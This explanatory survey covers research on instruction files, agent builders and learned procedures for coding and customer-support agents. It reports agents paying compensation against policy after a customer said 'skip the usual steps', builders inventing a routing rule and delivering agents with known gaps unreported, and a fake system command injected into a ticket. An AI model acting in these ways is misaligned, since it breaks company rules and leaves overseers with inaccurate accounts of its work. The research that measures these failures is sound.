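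An agent solved a task if its code passed all the tests. The developers' files raised the success rate by an average of 2.4 percentage points (p = 0.21). If the files had no effect, a difference at least this large would occur by chance about one time in five, so the result is weak evidence of a benefit. Generated files lowered the success rate by 0.5 points on SWE-bench and 2 points on the new tasks, but chance could easily explain both drops. The success rate was higher with the developers' files than with the generated ones, by more than chance would readily explain (p = 0.038).

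Gloaguen and colleagues report that cost rose by more than 20% overall. Generated files raised it by 20% on SWE-bench and 23% on the new tasks, while the developers' files raised it by at most 19%. The agents took more steps, ran more tests and read more files.

They did this largely because they were following instructions. Agents used uv, a tool for managing Python software, 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and almost never otherwise. They used a project's own tools 2.5 times per task when the file named them and fewer than 0.05 times when it didn't. Voria and colleagues found that agents ignored many instructions, but the findings are compatible because naming a tool that the agent needs anyway is about the easiest kind of instruction to follow.

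By contrast, agents given an overview of the project took about as many steps to reach the relevant files as agents without one. GPT-5.1 mini took more steps with one, partly because it searched for the context file and reread it, sometimes repeatedly, although the harness had already loaded it.

The agents could follow the files without scoring higher because the tests checked whether the code worked. In the invented refund project, an agent's code might pass even if the agent stored every amount in the wrong format, edited the auditors' archive and changed the approval limit without asking, while an agent that followed every line could fail because of an arithmetic mistake. For the new tasks, the researchers asked for tests that would accept any working solution, which is fair to the agents but leaves team conventions out of the score. They also had a model rewrite the often vague task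 descriptions to be precise, so the agents may have needed less background than they would in a real team.

The study therefore gives little reason to expect a context file to make an agent a better programmer. The files may still pass on a team's way of working, and the study recommends limiting them to requirements that the agent can't find elsewhere in the project.

### Khatri's test of three ways to deliver the file

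Khatri (2026), in *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, asked whether the problem was how the context was delivered. Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Codex with GPT-5.5 worked with no context, with the whole AGENTS.md in the prompt, or with topic files they could open when needed. The 17 tasks came from three Python repositories. Both agents attempted 15 of the tasks, and 288 runs produced a valid score.

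| Context | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3% | 58.8% |
| Whole file in the prompt | 55.6% | 56.9% |
| Topic files opened when needed | 55.6% | 52.9% |

None of these differences is distinguishable from chance, but the experiment was too small to rule out a real effect. Khatri calculates that it would have missed even a 30-point effect more than 40% of the time, and that detecting a 10-point effect would take 120 to 200 tasks.

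Khatri examined near misses, runs that had failed only a few tests, and found mistakes in design and execution. In one task, the program had to renew its login before it expired, but the agent wrote code that tried again after a failure. Khatri gave both agents further attempts at this task and another near miss, and the project's real context file never turned a consistent failure into a success. A file written for that one task might have done so, but a team would have to know the solution in advance.

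One file did change how an agent worked. It included a warning that the full test suite took more than 20 minutes. Without the file, Claude ran the full suite 3.67 times per run on average. With the file in the prompt, it did so 2.44 times, and with the same text in a file it could open when needed, 1.67 times. It also finished about a quarter sooner. These figures come from five tasks or fewer and could be due to chance, but the warning is the sort of fact that an agent can't guess and that a team would tell a new colleague.

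Studies disagree about how instruction files affect cost. Voria and colleagues cite work by Lulla and colleagues in which agents with an AGENTS.md ran for 28.6% less time and used 16.6% fewer tokens, whereas Gloaguen and colleagues found higher costs. Khatri attributes the opposite results to how each experiment gave the file to its agents, not to any change in what the agents could do. The file's contents may also matter, since one good warning about slow tests may save time, while many extra duties add work.

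Newer models, such as Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, are more capable than all the models in both studies. They may make fewer of the programming mistakes that Khatri found, but somebody will still have to tell them about the auditors.

### Retrieving a policy and keeping to it

The refund experiment in *Progressive Skill Discovery as Access Control for Tool-Using LLM Agents* is the closest test to a support team's work. It had three stages. The first two tested whether agents would look up a company's policy and keep to it when a customer objected, and the third compared written guidance with software checks.

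A business customer complained about an outage. The policy required the agent to check what the customer was entitled to, open a ticket and offer a 30-day extension. If the customer declined, the agent had to offer a 50% service credit, once, and only then could it consider a refund. No model could have known this order from its training. The agents had to fetch the policy with a tool, and their instructions told them to do so. Six models, from the small Ministral 3 14B to Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, each made five attempts in each of three arrangements, which gives 30 runs per arrangement:

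| Result, out of 30 runs | One agent with all tools | Several specialised agents | SKILDER |
|---|---|---|---|
| First request: retrieved the policy | 30 | 30 | 29 |
| First request: handled it correctly | 22 | 12 | 19 |
| Customer pushed back: retrieved the policy | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Customer pushed back: recorded the credit offer | 20 | 14 | 20 |
| Customer pushed back: handled it correctly | 20 | 9 | 19 |

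Retrieval worked in 179 of 180 runs, but the agents handled only 53 of 90 first requests correctly, and 48 of 90 when the customer refused the extension and demanded a refund. Pressure from the customer therefore explains little of the failure. Most often, the agent failed on the first request because it described the extension in its reply but did not use the tool that records the offer, so the customer would have received an offer that the company had no record of.

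The agents rarely gave in at this point. Only 5 of the 90 runs paid a refund before the customer had declined the credit.

The company that sells SKILDER ran the experiment, in a simulation with invented customers, but it found little advantage for its product on these two stages, where a single agent with every tool did about as well. Fixed rules scored the runs from the recorded actions, so no model had to judge what counted as following the policy. The retrieval rate was probably high in large part because the agents were told to look up the policy, since the agents in Yang, He and Zhou's study hardly ever opened a policy file unprompted.

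### What a team cannot write down

A written rule covers the cases its author had in mind. The invented support team's skill has the agent offer a voucher before a refund. If the late parcel was a wreath that arrived the day after the funeral, no experienced support worker would offer a voucher, but probably nobody would have thought to write that exception down beforehand. The team can add a line about funerals afterwards, but it won't cover the next case that nobody foresaw.

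A reader who knows the reason for a rule can sometimes tell when it doesn't apply. If the skill explained that vouchers are meant to bring customers back to the shop, a capable model might see that this was the wrong moment. In Zarzycki's census, 74.0% of instructions gave no reason, and nearly half the projects did not state a single exception. These figures are estimates because models did the sorting.

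Other rules are missing because people don't know that they follow them. At Google, engineers left executives out of routine bugs, and Team Agent broke this unstated rule when it tagged a vice-president. Asked beforehand to list their working rules, the engineers would probably have described how they review code and when they meet. They would probably not have thought of this one, because no colleague had ever needed telling. People tend to notice such a rule when somebody breaks it, and one sentence in a context file is then enough to record it.

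Tacit judgement, such as a support worker's sense that a complaint is dishonest, is hard to write into an instruction file. She could list a few warning signs, but she weighs them against the hundreds of complaints she has handled, and an agent given only her list doesn't have those cases for comparison.

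## Building an agent from a company's documents and chats

An experienced support worker can write an instruction file from memory, at least for the rules she is able to state. But in many companies, nobody knows all the rules, or the people who do have no time to write them down. The rules are scattered across old handbooks, spreadsheets, emails and chats. Companies increasingly use a coding agent, or "builder", to read these records and write the support agent that will deal with customers.

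### From records to a working agent

Suppose the invented online shop had never written a skill for refunds. A builder that started from the shop's records would have to get five things right:

1. **Find the rules.** The $500 limit may appear in a single chat message, among thousands about other matters.
2. **Decide which version is in force.** The archived handbook page gives $200, the chat gives $500, and a draft that the team never adopted gives $300.
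3. **Store the rules** where the support agent can reach them, because the whole archive won't fit into its context window.
4. **Retrieve the right rule** when a customer writes.
5. **Apply it,** which may mean asking the customer for a missing fact, checking the order and making the payment with the right tool.

Rules are hard to find because people seldom label them as rules. A search for "refund policy" would miss a message that reads "fine, 500 from Monday". *τ^τ-Bench* (Shi, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026) used models to write realistic company emails for a test of agent builders. It banned phrases such as "this supersedes earlier guidance", on the grounds that people announce a decision and move on, then announce a different one in a later email.

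Records can disagree because one is older than another, as with the shop's two limits, or because two systems hold different versions of the same fact. *MMEnterprise-Bench* (2026) tests agents on both kinds of conflict. In one question from *Era by Eon* (2026), two customer databases give different amounts for the same deal, and the agent has to work out which amount the company's forecast uses. To resolve such conflicts, the agent has to notice evidence in the records, such as a field that names the main system, the date on which a project stopped changing, or a line that limits how long a price holds.

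Models often rely on the wrong source when sources conflict. *An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon* (2026) tested models with planted chat messages saying that a support ticket had been reopened, while the ticket system recorded it as solved. Sixteen of 19 models relied on the chat, and they reported the ticket as open in 47 of 57 runs. Claude Opus 5.5 got the status right in all three of its runs. The ticket system is the authority on whether a ticket is open, but a chat may be the only record of a new refund limit, so a general rule to trust databases over chats would not solve the problem.

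### Ways to store the rules and look them up

Builders can leave the documents as they are or rewrite them, and they can give the support agent different ways of looking things up. The main designs are these:

- **An index over raw documents.** Software cuts the documents into passages and indexes them by their words, their meaning or both. To index by meaning, a model turns each passage into a list of numbers, so that passages on similar subjects get similar numbers. The agent sends a query and gets back the few passages that match best.
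- **Shell commands on files.** The documents stay as ordinary files. The agent searches them with commands such as grep, which finds exact text, and opens the files it wants. *Beyond Semantic Similarity* (2026) calls this "direct corpus interaction", since it needs neither preparation nor a separate search system.
- **Compiled notes or a graph.** The builder rewrites the documents as short linked notes, one per topic, often called an LLM wiki. *Beyond Memory* (2026) traces the pattern to a proposal that the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy made in April 2026. In a knowledge graph, the builder instead stores single facts and the links between them, such as a refund limit linked to the role that approves exceptions.
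- **Prompt modules.** The builder rewrites the rules as instructions and divides them into modules small enough for the model to read in full. The support agent has no search tool.

Compiling takes more work at the start, which *Retrieval as Reasoning* (2026) lists as a limitation of its wiki system. The paper also notes that choosing the right page may become harder once a wiki has tens of thousands of them. Compiling also requires deciding what to do with old rules. *Beyond Memory* describes a wiki that overwrites outdated claims, while the paper's own design keeps them in place. Overwriting keeps the agent from finding the old refund limit, but it also erases the record of what the team used to do.

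### The set-up of Context2Agent Bench

*Context2Agent Bench* (Devanathan, E and colleagues, November 2026) is the most thorough comparison of these designs. It gave each builder a company's documents and chats, a description of its ticket system, a few example tickets, and up to 90 minutes to produce a support agent. The researchers then removed the documents, so the agent had to handle simulated customers' problems with only what the builder had saved for it.

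The benchmark has 668 tickets in three environments:

| Environment | Documents and chats | Design of the agent | Tickets | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redwood Inference, an invented company that runs AI models for other businesses | 26, growing to 79 | Builder's choice | 290 | 7 |
| Skyway Air, an invented airline | 10,398, growing to 10,684 | One of six set designs | 311 | 36 |
| Knowledge Perturbations, five versions of Redwood's early records | 22 to 60 in each | Builder's choice | 67 | 7 |

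Redwood and Skyway each went through six policy stages: a first build and five updates. At each update, the researchers added documents, edited some pages and archived others without giving the builder a list of changes. The builder had to revise its existing agent, and on Skyway it was also not allowed to compare the new documents with a saved copy of the old ones.

Seven models, including Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 4 Carbon, built customer support agents. Every finished agent ran on the same model, GPT-5.6 Sol, so differences in the results reflect what the builders made. The 50 runs produced 15,571 conversations.

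A program graded each ticket by its final state, such as the category the agent had chosen and the credits it had issued. An agent failed the whole ticket if it made one wrong entry or forbidden payment. Many tickets came in pairs with the same opening message but different facts and correct outcomes, so an agent that guessed the same answer for both would fail at least one. On Redwood and Skyway, each customer also behaved in one of 14 ways. Some cooperated, while others were vague, demanded a manager or corrected themselves halfway through.

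Each combination of builder, environment and design ran only once, so a gap of a few points between two builders may be luck. The comparison of designs is more reliable because it pools six builders and 1,866 conversations for each design. A model played the customers, and the researchers checked that every ticket had a single right answer, which a real company's records don't guarantee. Devanathan and colleagues work at Observe.AI and New Measure, companies in the customer-support business, so they have a commercial interest in the subject. They published the agents and conversations, so others can check the results.

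### Rule recall and rule precision

Besides grading tickets, Devanathan and colleagues measured how well each builder had collected the rules. Rule recall is the share of the needed rules that the built agent contains. Rule precision is the share of the agent's rule versions that are in force, rather than replaced or still in draft.

Suppose the online shop's refund tickets need four rules:

- Offer a voucher first.
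- Refund up to $500.
- Send larger amounts to the refunds lead.
- Count a parcel as late from the promised delivery date.

A builder saves the first three but misses the rule about lateness. It also saves the old $200 limit and the abandoned draft with its $300 limit. The agent now contains three of the four needed rules, and three of the five versions it contains are in force:

- Rule recall = 3 ÷ 4 = 75%
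- Rule precision = 3 ÷ 5 = 60%

If the builder adds the missing rule, recall rises to 100% and precision to 4 ÷ 6, or 67%. If it deletes the two outdated limits instead, precision rises to 100% but recall stays at 75%. A builder that copied every record into the agent would have perfect recall and poor precision.

To measure this, a model searched each agent's files for every rule. It had to give an exact quotation for each rule it reported finding, and a program rejected any quotation that did not appear in the files. This guards against made-up findings, though the model could still miss a rule that the builder had worded differently.

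The builders handled the trade-off differently on Skyway. GPT-6.1 Sol kept every source document behind short summaries. This preserved almost every needed rule but also kept outdated drafts, and its agents finished in the middle of the field. Claude Opus 5.5 wrote clean notes on current policy and led from the first stage. DeepSeek's model dismissed the internal chats as "distractors", although they contained some of the rules. Later updates seldom made up for a poor first build, because each one changed only a few rules in the existing structure.

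GPT-6.1 Sol's builds cost about a fifth as much as Claude Opus 5.5's. But its agents had to read nearly twice as much text per ticket and cost more than twice as much to run, so GPT-6.1 Sol was more expensive over a full Skyway run.

### How the designs compared

The knowledge graph, the prompt modules and the compiled notes read with shell commands scored within one percentage point of one another on Skyway Air. The index over raw documents scored 13 points lower. Shell commands scored 9 to 10 points higher than an index, whether the agent used raw documents or compiled notes.

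Devanathan and colleagues explain that the index is weak because it can return a passage without its context. An airline's rule may have conditions in several paragraphs, and an index can return one without the others, or without the heading that marks the page as a draft. An agent with shell commands can list a page's headings and search for words like "archived" before it reads the relevant part.

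The differences were larger when a rule had changed. This table gives the share of tickets that passed:

| Design | New rule | Unchanged rule | Changed rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge graph | 59% | 53% | 55% |
| Compiled notes, shell commands | 57% | 56% | 51% |
| Prompt modules | 57% | 54% | 51% |
| Raw documents, shell commands | 56% | 52% | 45% |
| Compiled notes, index | 49% | 45% | 46% |
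| Raw documents, index | 47% | 41% | 34% |

The two designs with raw documents scored 11 to 13 points lower on changed rules than on new ones. The four compiled designs, including the graph and the prompt modules, scored 3 to 7 points lower before rounding. A builder that rewrites its notes replaces the old rule, but with raw documents the old page stays beside the new one, and the support agent has to work out which applies during a conversation.

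Tickets about changed rules may be harder than tickets about new ones for other reasons, but all six designs faced the same tickets. Comparing changed rules with unchanged ones also gives a similar, smaller pattern. Both raw designs lost 7 points, while the compiled designs ranged from a loss of 5 to a gain of 2.

In one ticket, a passenger's vegetarian meal was missing and the flight landed more than four hours late. At first, the airline owed $50 for the meal and $150 for the delay. The second update raised the delay payment to $175, and the fourth raised the meal payment to $60. Claude Opus 5.5 built two agents that used an index to handle this ticket. The agent with compiled notes passed at all six stages, while the one with raw documents passed only once. After the third update, the raw-document agent searched for the new compensation rule but paid $200, an amount it found in an outdated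 draft.

Across 288 attempts at the two tickets that ran through every stage, no agent paid the replaced amount, $150, once the higher amount applied. For this rule, at least, the danger came from a draft that looked current rather than from the replaced amount.

A builder can also miss a change. At Redwood's first update, Claude Sonnet 5.5 selected documents by modification date and overlooked the newly added files, and its results dropped sharply. The new rules never reached the agent, so no choice of index or notes would have helped.

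*τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) supports shell commands less strongly. It tested agents at an invented bank with 698 documents. The agents succeeded in 19.2% of attempts on average with shell commands and in about 17% with the three indexes. The advantage appeared only with recent models that reason at length before answering, and shell commands made each reply slower. When agents searched Skyway's compiled notes, by contrast, shell commands cut the typical time per ticket by more than half, probably because the agents had less to search through.

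The harness can even change which kind of search is more accurate. *Is Grep All You Need?* (Sen, Kasturi and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 116 questions about long past conversations. When the harness put search results directly into the context window, exact text search beat search by meaning for every combination of harness and model. When the harness saved the results to a file that the model had to open, search by meaning won in five of ten combinations. With Codex and GPT-5.4, the accuracy of text search fell from 93.1% to 55.2%. A team would therefore do well to test both kinds of search in its own harness, using questions it knows the answers to.

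Findings also differ on the cost of compiled notes. On Skyway, agents with notes cost less than half as much per ticket as agents with raw documents, and after about 80 tickets the savings had covered the extra cost of building and updating the notes. In *Single-Round Vector RAG vs an LLM-Compiled Wiki*, Cochran (2026) had Claude Opus 4.7 answer 13 questions about 24 research papers, using a compiled wiki and a vector index. Models that judged the answers rated those from the wiki better at connecting the papers' findings, but the wiki answers used about 21 times as many tokens as those from the index.

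The two results come from different comparisons. Cochran's index fetched passages once per question, while the wiki agent could browse for up to 30 turns. On Skyway, agents could search repeatedly in either kind of material, so shorter notes saved money at every step. When Cochran tried an index that broke each question into parts, it closed most of the gap in quality and still used fewer tokens than the wiki. Compiled notes are therefore most likely to be worthwhile for a team with many tickets and rules that change often. A good index may be enough for occasional questions about a few stable documents.

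### Failures with the right rule on file

In all three environments, most of the checks that agents failed concerned rules already in their files. At Redwood, agents typically guessed a value, closed the ticket too early or passed it to a person when they should have asked the customer a question. On Skyway, failures split almost evenly among missing rules, facts the agent never got from the customer, and mistakes in carrying out a rule. Even when the agent had every rule it needed for a Skyway ticket, it failed about four times in ten.

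One Skyway customer asked for compensation after a cancellation and told the agent to "skip the usual steps". The airline had announced the cancellation five days ahead, and its rule allowed compensation only when customers got less than 72 hours' notice. Agents paid in 27 of 36 attempts, including 23 of the 31 in which their files contained the rule. They were much better at resisting an obvious trick. When a message contained a fake system command to issue a $500 credit, no agent issued the credit in 144 attempts.

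Agents also acted before they had the facts. In another ticket, a customer said that two passengers had flown, intending to correct this to one later in the conversation. Agents failed this ticket in all 144 attempts. They issued a credit in 128 conversations, 123 of which ended before the customer could make the correction. An agent can hardly predict such a correction, but it could repeat the details and wait for the customer to confirm them before issuing a credit. Across Redwood and Skyway, straightforward, cooperative customers got the right result 66% of the time, and customers who corrected themselves got it less than half as often.

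The model that talks to customers does not cause all of these failures. The scoring counts a rule as present if its text is anywhere in the agent's files, even if the agent never opens the page. This matters most for agents that use shell commands to read raw documents, since every page is still on disk. When the rule was available, these agents made runtime mistakes on four in ten tickets, compared with about one in four for agents with prompt modules, which put the rules in the model's prompt.

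The builder also wrote the software that let an agent pay in its first reply. Few agents refused the cancellation payment, and most of those that did had step-by-step checklists of conditions. So, according to the finding, many of the remaining problems are in how an agent asks, checks and acts. A team can fix some of them in the agent's software without waiting for a better model.

*τ-Knowledge* supports the view that agents need to do more than find the right text. Even when Shi, Zytek and colleagues gave agents exactly the documents they needed, the best model, Claude Opus 4.5, succeeded in 39.7% of attempts, compared with 24.7% when it used shell search. Agents overlooked how one policy affected another, or did two tasks in an order that made the second impossible.

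Newer models do better on this bank test. Sierra, the company behind the test, reported in its update *τ-knowledge* (2026) that GPT-5.5 scored 37.4% when it had to search for the documents itself. The strongest agents searched again whenever a customer raised something new. By December 2026, Qwen3.8 Max led Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking Benchmark* with 51.3%. A model newer than GPT-5.6 Sol might also make fewer runtime mistakes on Skyway, in which case missing rules would account for a larger share of the failures.

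Outdated rules did less harm than missing ones, unless there were many of them. Agents given the raw documents and shell commands scored within a few points of the best designs, even though nearly a third of the current rules in their files appeared alongside outdated versions. On one hotel-refund ticket, agents with three or four outdated versions in their files passed all 14 attempts. But on Skyway tickets where the agent had every rule it needed, the pass rate fell from about seven in ten to one in three when the files contained six or more outdated versions.

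The old versions may not explain all of that fall. Rules that have changed many times may also be more complicated, and the measure doesn't show whether an agent used an outdated version when it made a mistake. Still, an agent that finds six conflicting refund limits has more chances to choose the wrong one than an agent that finds two, so a team has good reason to archive old rules where the agent can't search them.

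### What happened when a clause was missing

For Knowledge Perturbations, the researchers kept the tickets the same and damaged the documents in four ways. They split rules across pages, added dated drafts that contradicted current policy, buried the rules among unrelated pages, or deleted decisive clauses from two rules. The deletions did by far the most harm, lowering builders' scores by a median of 15 percentage points.

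Accuracy stayed about the same with the contradictions and unrelated pages included. These collections had at most 60 documents, so the builders could read all of them and discard what didn't apply. The contradictory pages also carried a date or a label such as "draft". Real companies commonly have undated pages that disagree, and those would be harder to resolve.

One deleted clause had specified which team handles requests to export audit logs, the records of who did what in a customer's account. It was replaced by a statement that the routing was "pending platform ownership update". The agent was supposed to leave the team field alone or pass the ticket to a person. Each of the seven builders was tested on this with ten tickets, and only 8 of the 70 attempts passed. In 57 attempts, the agent sent the request to a team called Eng Platform, and in 17 of those it also told the customer so.

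This answer came from the builders and was not made up by the support agents during the conversations. All seven builders had given their agents a line about where to route these requests. Claude Opus 5.5, for example, had found Eng Platform listed as an emergency contact and turned that into a rule about ordinary tickets. Even the attempts that passed did so because the agent put off choosing a team until it had collected more details, not because it had noticed the gap.

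The scoring attributed all the wrong routings to the support agents, since there was no rule for a builder to have missed. This makes the share of failures that arose at runtime look larger than it was. As a precaution, a builder could list every rule for which it found no source and show the list to the team before the agent starts work. Someone who knew the answer could then fill the gap in a minute.

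### Builders that could ask a client

τ^τ-Bench, by Shi, Dhandhania and colleagues, has 53 tasks in which a builder must produce a customer-service agent for an airline, a shop, a telephone company or a bank. Unlike builders in Context2Agent Bench, who had nobody to ask, the builder can question a simulated client who knows things that the records leave out. The builder must also keep within a budget for running the finished agent. Each task ends when the agent is delivered, so the benchmark does not test updates.

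The best builder was Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code, whose agents handled 23.9% of test conversations correctly. Agents made by an expert working with a model handled 82.2%. The expert was one of the benchmark's creators and knew the correct rules, so this figure is an upper limit that an ordinary developer would not reach. Some of the creators work at Sierra, which sells customer-service agents and, like Observe.AI, has a commercial interest in the subject.

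Here the biggest losses came from rules the builders had never read. For the tasks that covered the whole bank, each builder ran 22 to 53 text searches, worked from the results, and opened fewer than 80 of about 1,700 files. The finished agents passed about 1% of their tests. When asked to recommend a credit card, one agent replied that it had no verified list of the bank's cards.

This seems to contradict Devanathan and colleagues' finding, but the amount of policy differs greatly between the two benchmarks. The bank's records contain 2,969 separate facts, while Skyway's 10,000 documents contain only 21 to 32 rules, though the benchmarks count in slightly different units. Within Context2Agent Bench, too, missing rules caused a larger share of failures on Skyway than in Redwood's small collection. Collecting policy probably accounts for more of the difficulty at companies that have more of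 it.

The bank tasks also show a limit of keyword search. A support agent handling a late parcel knows roughly what to look for, but a builder has to discover rules that nobody has mentioned to it, and it can't search for a word it doesn't know it needs. Somebody therefore has to read each document before the builder can safely leave it out.

Asking the client would have filled other gaps. In the tasks with a client, 20 to 25 requirements typically existed only in the client's instructions, yet the builders the researchers examined asked at most four questions before delivering. Across all such tasks, agents averaged 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1 when their builders asked nothing, and 0.50 when their builders asked four or more questions. The builders that asked more may also have been better in other ways. But in some cases, not asking clearly hurt the result. One builder wrote a list of open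 questions and never sent it. Another searched three times for a memo about a minimum deposit, decided that the gap was "inherent to the task" and delivered the agent without the figure, although the client knew it was $2,500.

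## Learning procedures from completed work

A builder can draw only on what people wrote down, but a working agent can also learn from records of its own tasks. Its harness can save each request, what the agent looked up and every action it took. These records include small details that people would not think to put in a handbook, such as which screen shows the delivery date. Several research groups have had agents turn these records into procedures, which the harness supplies as text in later sessions.

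### The loop in Agent Workflow Memory

Many later systems build on a method from 2024 or compare themselves with it. Wang, Mao and colleagues (2024), in *Agent Workflow Memory*, had an agent carry out tasks on websites one after another and learn from each task before it started the next. After every task, the method goes through the same steps:

1. **Collect the run.** The harness saves the request and, for each step, what the agent saw and what it did.
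2. **Judge success.** A model reads the run and answers yes or no to whether the agent did what the user asked. Only runs with a yes go further.
3. **Extract common steps.** A model picks out routines that are likely to recur, usually smaller than the whole task. From an order for cat food, it might keep only the search for a product.
4. **Replace particulars with variables.** "Dry cat food" becomes {product-name}.
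5. **Store** each routine with a short description of its purpose.
6. **Add it to the prompt** for later tasks on the same website.

Suppose the invented online shop tells its agent to offer vouchers before refunds but has no procedure for late parcels. A customer writes that order 4417, worth $62, came a week late. The agent looks up the order, compares the two dates and offers a voucher. The customer declines, so the agent refunds $62 and confirms this in writing. The judging model answers yes, and the method stores something like this:

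```
Refund a late order
1. Look up {order-id} and compare the promised date with the delivery date.
2. If the order was late, offer a voucher for {order-total}.
3. If the customer declines, refund {order-total} and confirm in writing.
```

It might also store the first line separately as a way to check whether an order was late, which would help when a customer only wants to know where a parcel is.

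The next late parcel should now take less trial and error. But this run involved only $62, so the shop's $500 limit never came up and isn't in the stored procedure. If the next customer wants $800 back, an agent that follows the third line will pay. The limit has to reach the agent some other way, such as through its loaded instructions, and the agent has to notice that the limit overrides the procedure. The procedure records what the agent did in one set of circumstances, but its variables make it look more general than it is.

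Wang and colleagues tested the method with GPT-4 on WebArena, a set of 812 tasks on five websites that include a shop and a forum. The agent succeeded in 35.5% of tasks. The best earlier agent without handwritten help scored 23.5%, and a version of it that saw web pages in the same format as Wang's agent scored 15.0%. The learned routines also did slightly better than a system with 14 workflows that human experts had written for these tasks, which scored 33.0%. They reduced the average number of steps from 7.9 to 5.9. On the map website, most of the improvement came within the first 40 tasks. The agent first learned to find a place by name, then used that routine as the start of a longer one for finding a postcode.

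Wang and colleagues also found that when the judging model passed a failed run, the method stored a wrong routine, which could make later work worse. They found that agents also had trouble recognising when to depart from a routine. In one variant, each routine became a single command that ran all its steps at once. A command for booking flights failed when the website required a choice between New York's airports, because the agent did not see the prompt until the command had finished.

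### Revising procedures and dividing them among agents

Agent Workflow Memory has no step for repairing a procedure that turns out to be wrong. *Memp* (Fang, Liang and colleagues, 2025) adds one. When an agent fails while using a stored procedure, a model reads the procedure and the failed run, then rewrites the procedure. For example, if the shop's agent refunded an order for being late when the customer had asked for a later delivery date, the new version might tell it to check for such requests first. Fang and colleagues compared rewriting with storing every run and with storing only the successful ones. All three approaches improved as the agent worked through more tasks. By the last group of tasks, rewriting was ahead, but by only 0.7 points.

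Most of Memp's gain came from having procedures at all. In ALFWorld, a text simulation of household jobs such as heating an egg, GPT-4o succeeded in 42.1% of test tasks without memory and 77.9% with records and summaries of correct past runs. Its average number of steps fell from 23.8 to 15.0. Results were mixed on TravelPlanner, where the agent plans trips. GPT-4o's score for common sense rose from 71.9 to 79.9, but its score for meeting the traveller's firm requirements, such as a budget, fell from 12.9 to 9.8. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score for firm requirements also fell, but Qwen2.5 72B's rose. The scores may have fallen because plans made for earlier travellers drew the models away from the current traveller's requests.

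When several agents work as a team, the system has to decide which agent should get which procedure. *LEGOMem* (Han, Couturier and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a coordinator divides each task among workers that handle email, calendars, spreadsheets and so on. From each successful run, a model writes one memory of the whole plan for the coordinator and smaller memories of single steps for the workers. In the shop, the coordinator would learn that an order check comes before a payment, and the payment worker would learn which fields to fill in.

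Han and colleagues used OfficeBench, a test of office tasks. They collected 93 successful runs on 148 practice tasks and then tried 152 others. The table gives the share of tasks that succeeded:

| Who had memory | GPT-4o in every role | GPT-4o coordinator, smaller GPT-4o-mini workers |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 45.8% | 35.3% |
| Workers only | 49.8% | 35.3% |
| Coordinator only | 53.3% | 47.6% |
| Both | 58.4% | 48.0% |

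The coordinator's memory mattered more in both teams. One task was to find the earliest email. Without memory, the team stopped after reading the first email. With memory, it read all of them and compared their times. The mistake was in the plan, so better instructions for opening an email would not have prevented it. If a team can maintain only a few procedures, this is a reason to start with those for dividing and ordering the work.

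Han and colleagues also tested a method called Synapse, which gives agents the complete records of similar runs. With GPT-4o in every role, Synapse reached 58.1%, almost as high as the divided memories. With the smaller model in every role, it reached 32.2%, compared with 38.2% for the divided memories. The weaker model benefited more from having the records divided, while the stronger one could evidently find what it needed in a long record.

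Separate memories still don't record how one agent's work depends on another's. An agent that stores clean cups may ask for a cup before the agent that washes them has finished. *SEPM* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) stores a procedure as a graph, in which an arrow from one step to another means the second must wait until the first has a confirmed result. In the shop, an arrow would run from the refunds lead's approval to the payment. *SEPM* also turns repeated failures into warnings attached to the procedure, and a revised procedure must pass several checks before the team uses it.

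With GPT-5 mini, SEPM raised the success rate from 59.7% to 89.6% on ALFWorld, from 12.4% to 38.3% on WebArena and from 41.7% to 54.7% on OfficeBench. It used about 18% more tokens on ALFWorld. When Liu and colleagues replaced the graphs with text that listed the same prerequisites, the success rate fell by 8 to 17 percentage points. Software can check the prerequisites in a graph before every step, without relying on the model to recall them from text.

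However, the learned procedures account for only part of these gains. SEPM also gives the agents a shared record of progress and corrects them when their plans diverge. On OfficeBench, the shared record alone raised success to 45.0%, and adding learned procedures raised it only to 45.3%. The rest of the gain came when Liu and colleagues added the corrections. But on ALFWorld, the procedures added 17 points.

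Newer models also leave less room for such gains. In *Don't Just Trust Your Memory* (Lee, Choi and colleagues, 2026), DeepSeek V4 Flash solved 94% of ALFWorld tasks without memory, compared with 42% for GPT-4o in the Memp study. The set-ups differ, so the comparison is rough. Across the eight sets of tasks in the newer study, Agent Workflow Memory raised the average score only from 79.5 to 81.6.

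### Agent teams that rewrite their own roles and rules

The systems so far learn how to do the work, but people decide which agents there are and who is in charge. Some research teams let the agents change that as well. Hwang, Choi and Lee (2026), in *Evolve Together, Fall into Place*, studied teams of agents in which a chair receives each task, calls on the others and submits the answer. After each batch of practice tasks, such a team can change at three levels:

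- **Individual:** each agent's own instructions, skills or memories change in the light of what happened.
- **Relations:** each agent writes notes on the teammates it worked with, including their strengths and weaknesses. It sees these notes in later tasks.
- **Team:** agents propose to add or remove roles, to rewrite one another's instructions, or to change the rules that everyone follows.

The software then tests changes made at the team level by having the old and new versions of the team attempt the same 20 problems, which neither has practised on. It undoes the changes only if the new version does clearly worse, for example if it solves 8 or fewer problems when the old version solves 10. Hwang and colleagues made the check lenient because rerunning the same team changed the result on about a third of the problems. With only 20 problems and that much chance variation, the check can stop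 a disastrous revision but will let many slightly harmful ones through.

The experiment combined three kinds of team, three ways for individuals to learn and three tests (web research, understanding large programs, and answering questions from documents), giving 27 settings. When agents evolved without an arrangement for working together, the gain was at most 4.3 points in 23 settings, including 11 where scores fell. Hwang and colleagues then tried three arrangements: collaboration, in which all agents share and review proposals; conformity, in which the chair decides alone; and competition, in which the agent with the best record becomes chair.

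Competition produced the largest success. On web research, a mixed team with one strong model reached 74.2%, while the same strong model evolving alone reached 49.2%. Before the team evolved, a weak planning agent chaired it and passed work to the strong agent. Competition made the strong agent the chair, and it then did nearly all the work itself. The team's average number of model calls per task fell from 46.8 to 19.4. The strong agent had also learned from its teammates, since it solved many problems that the same model missed after evolving alone.

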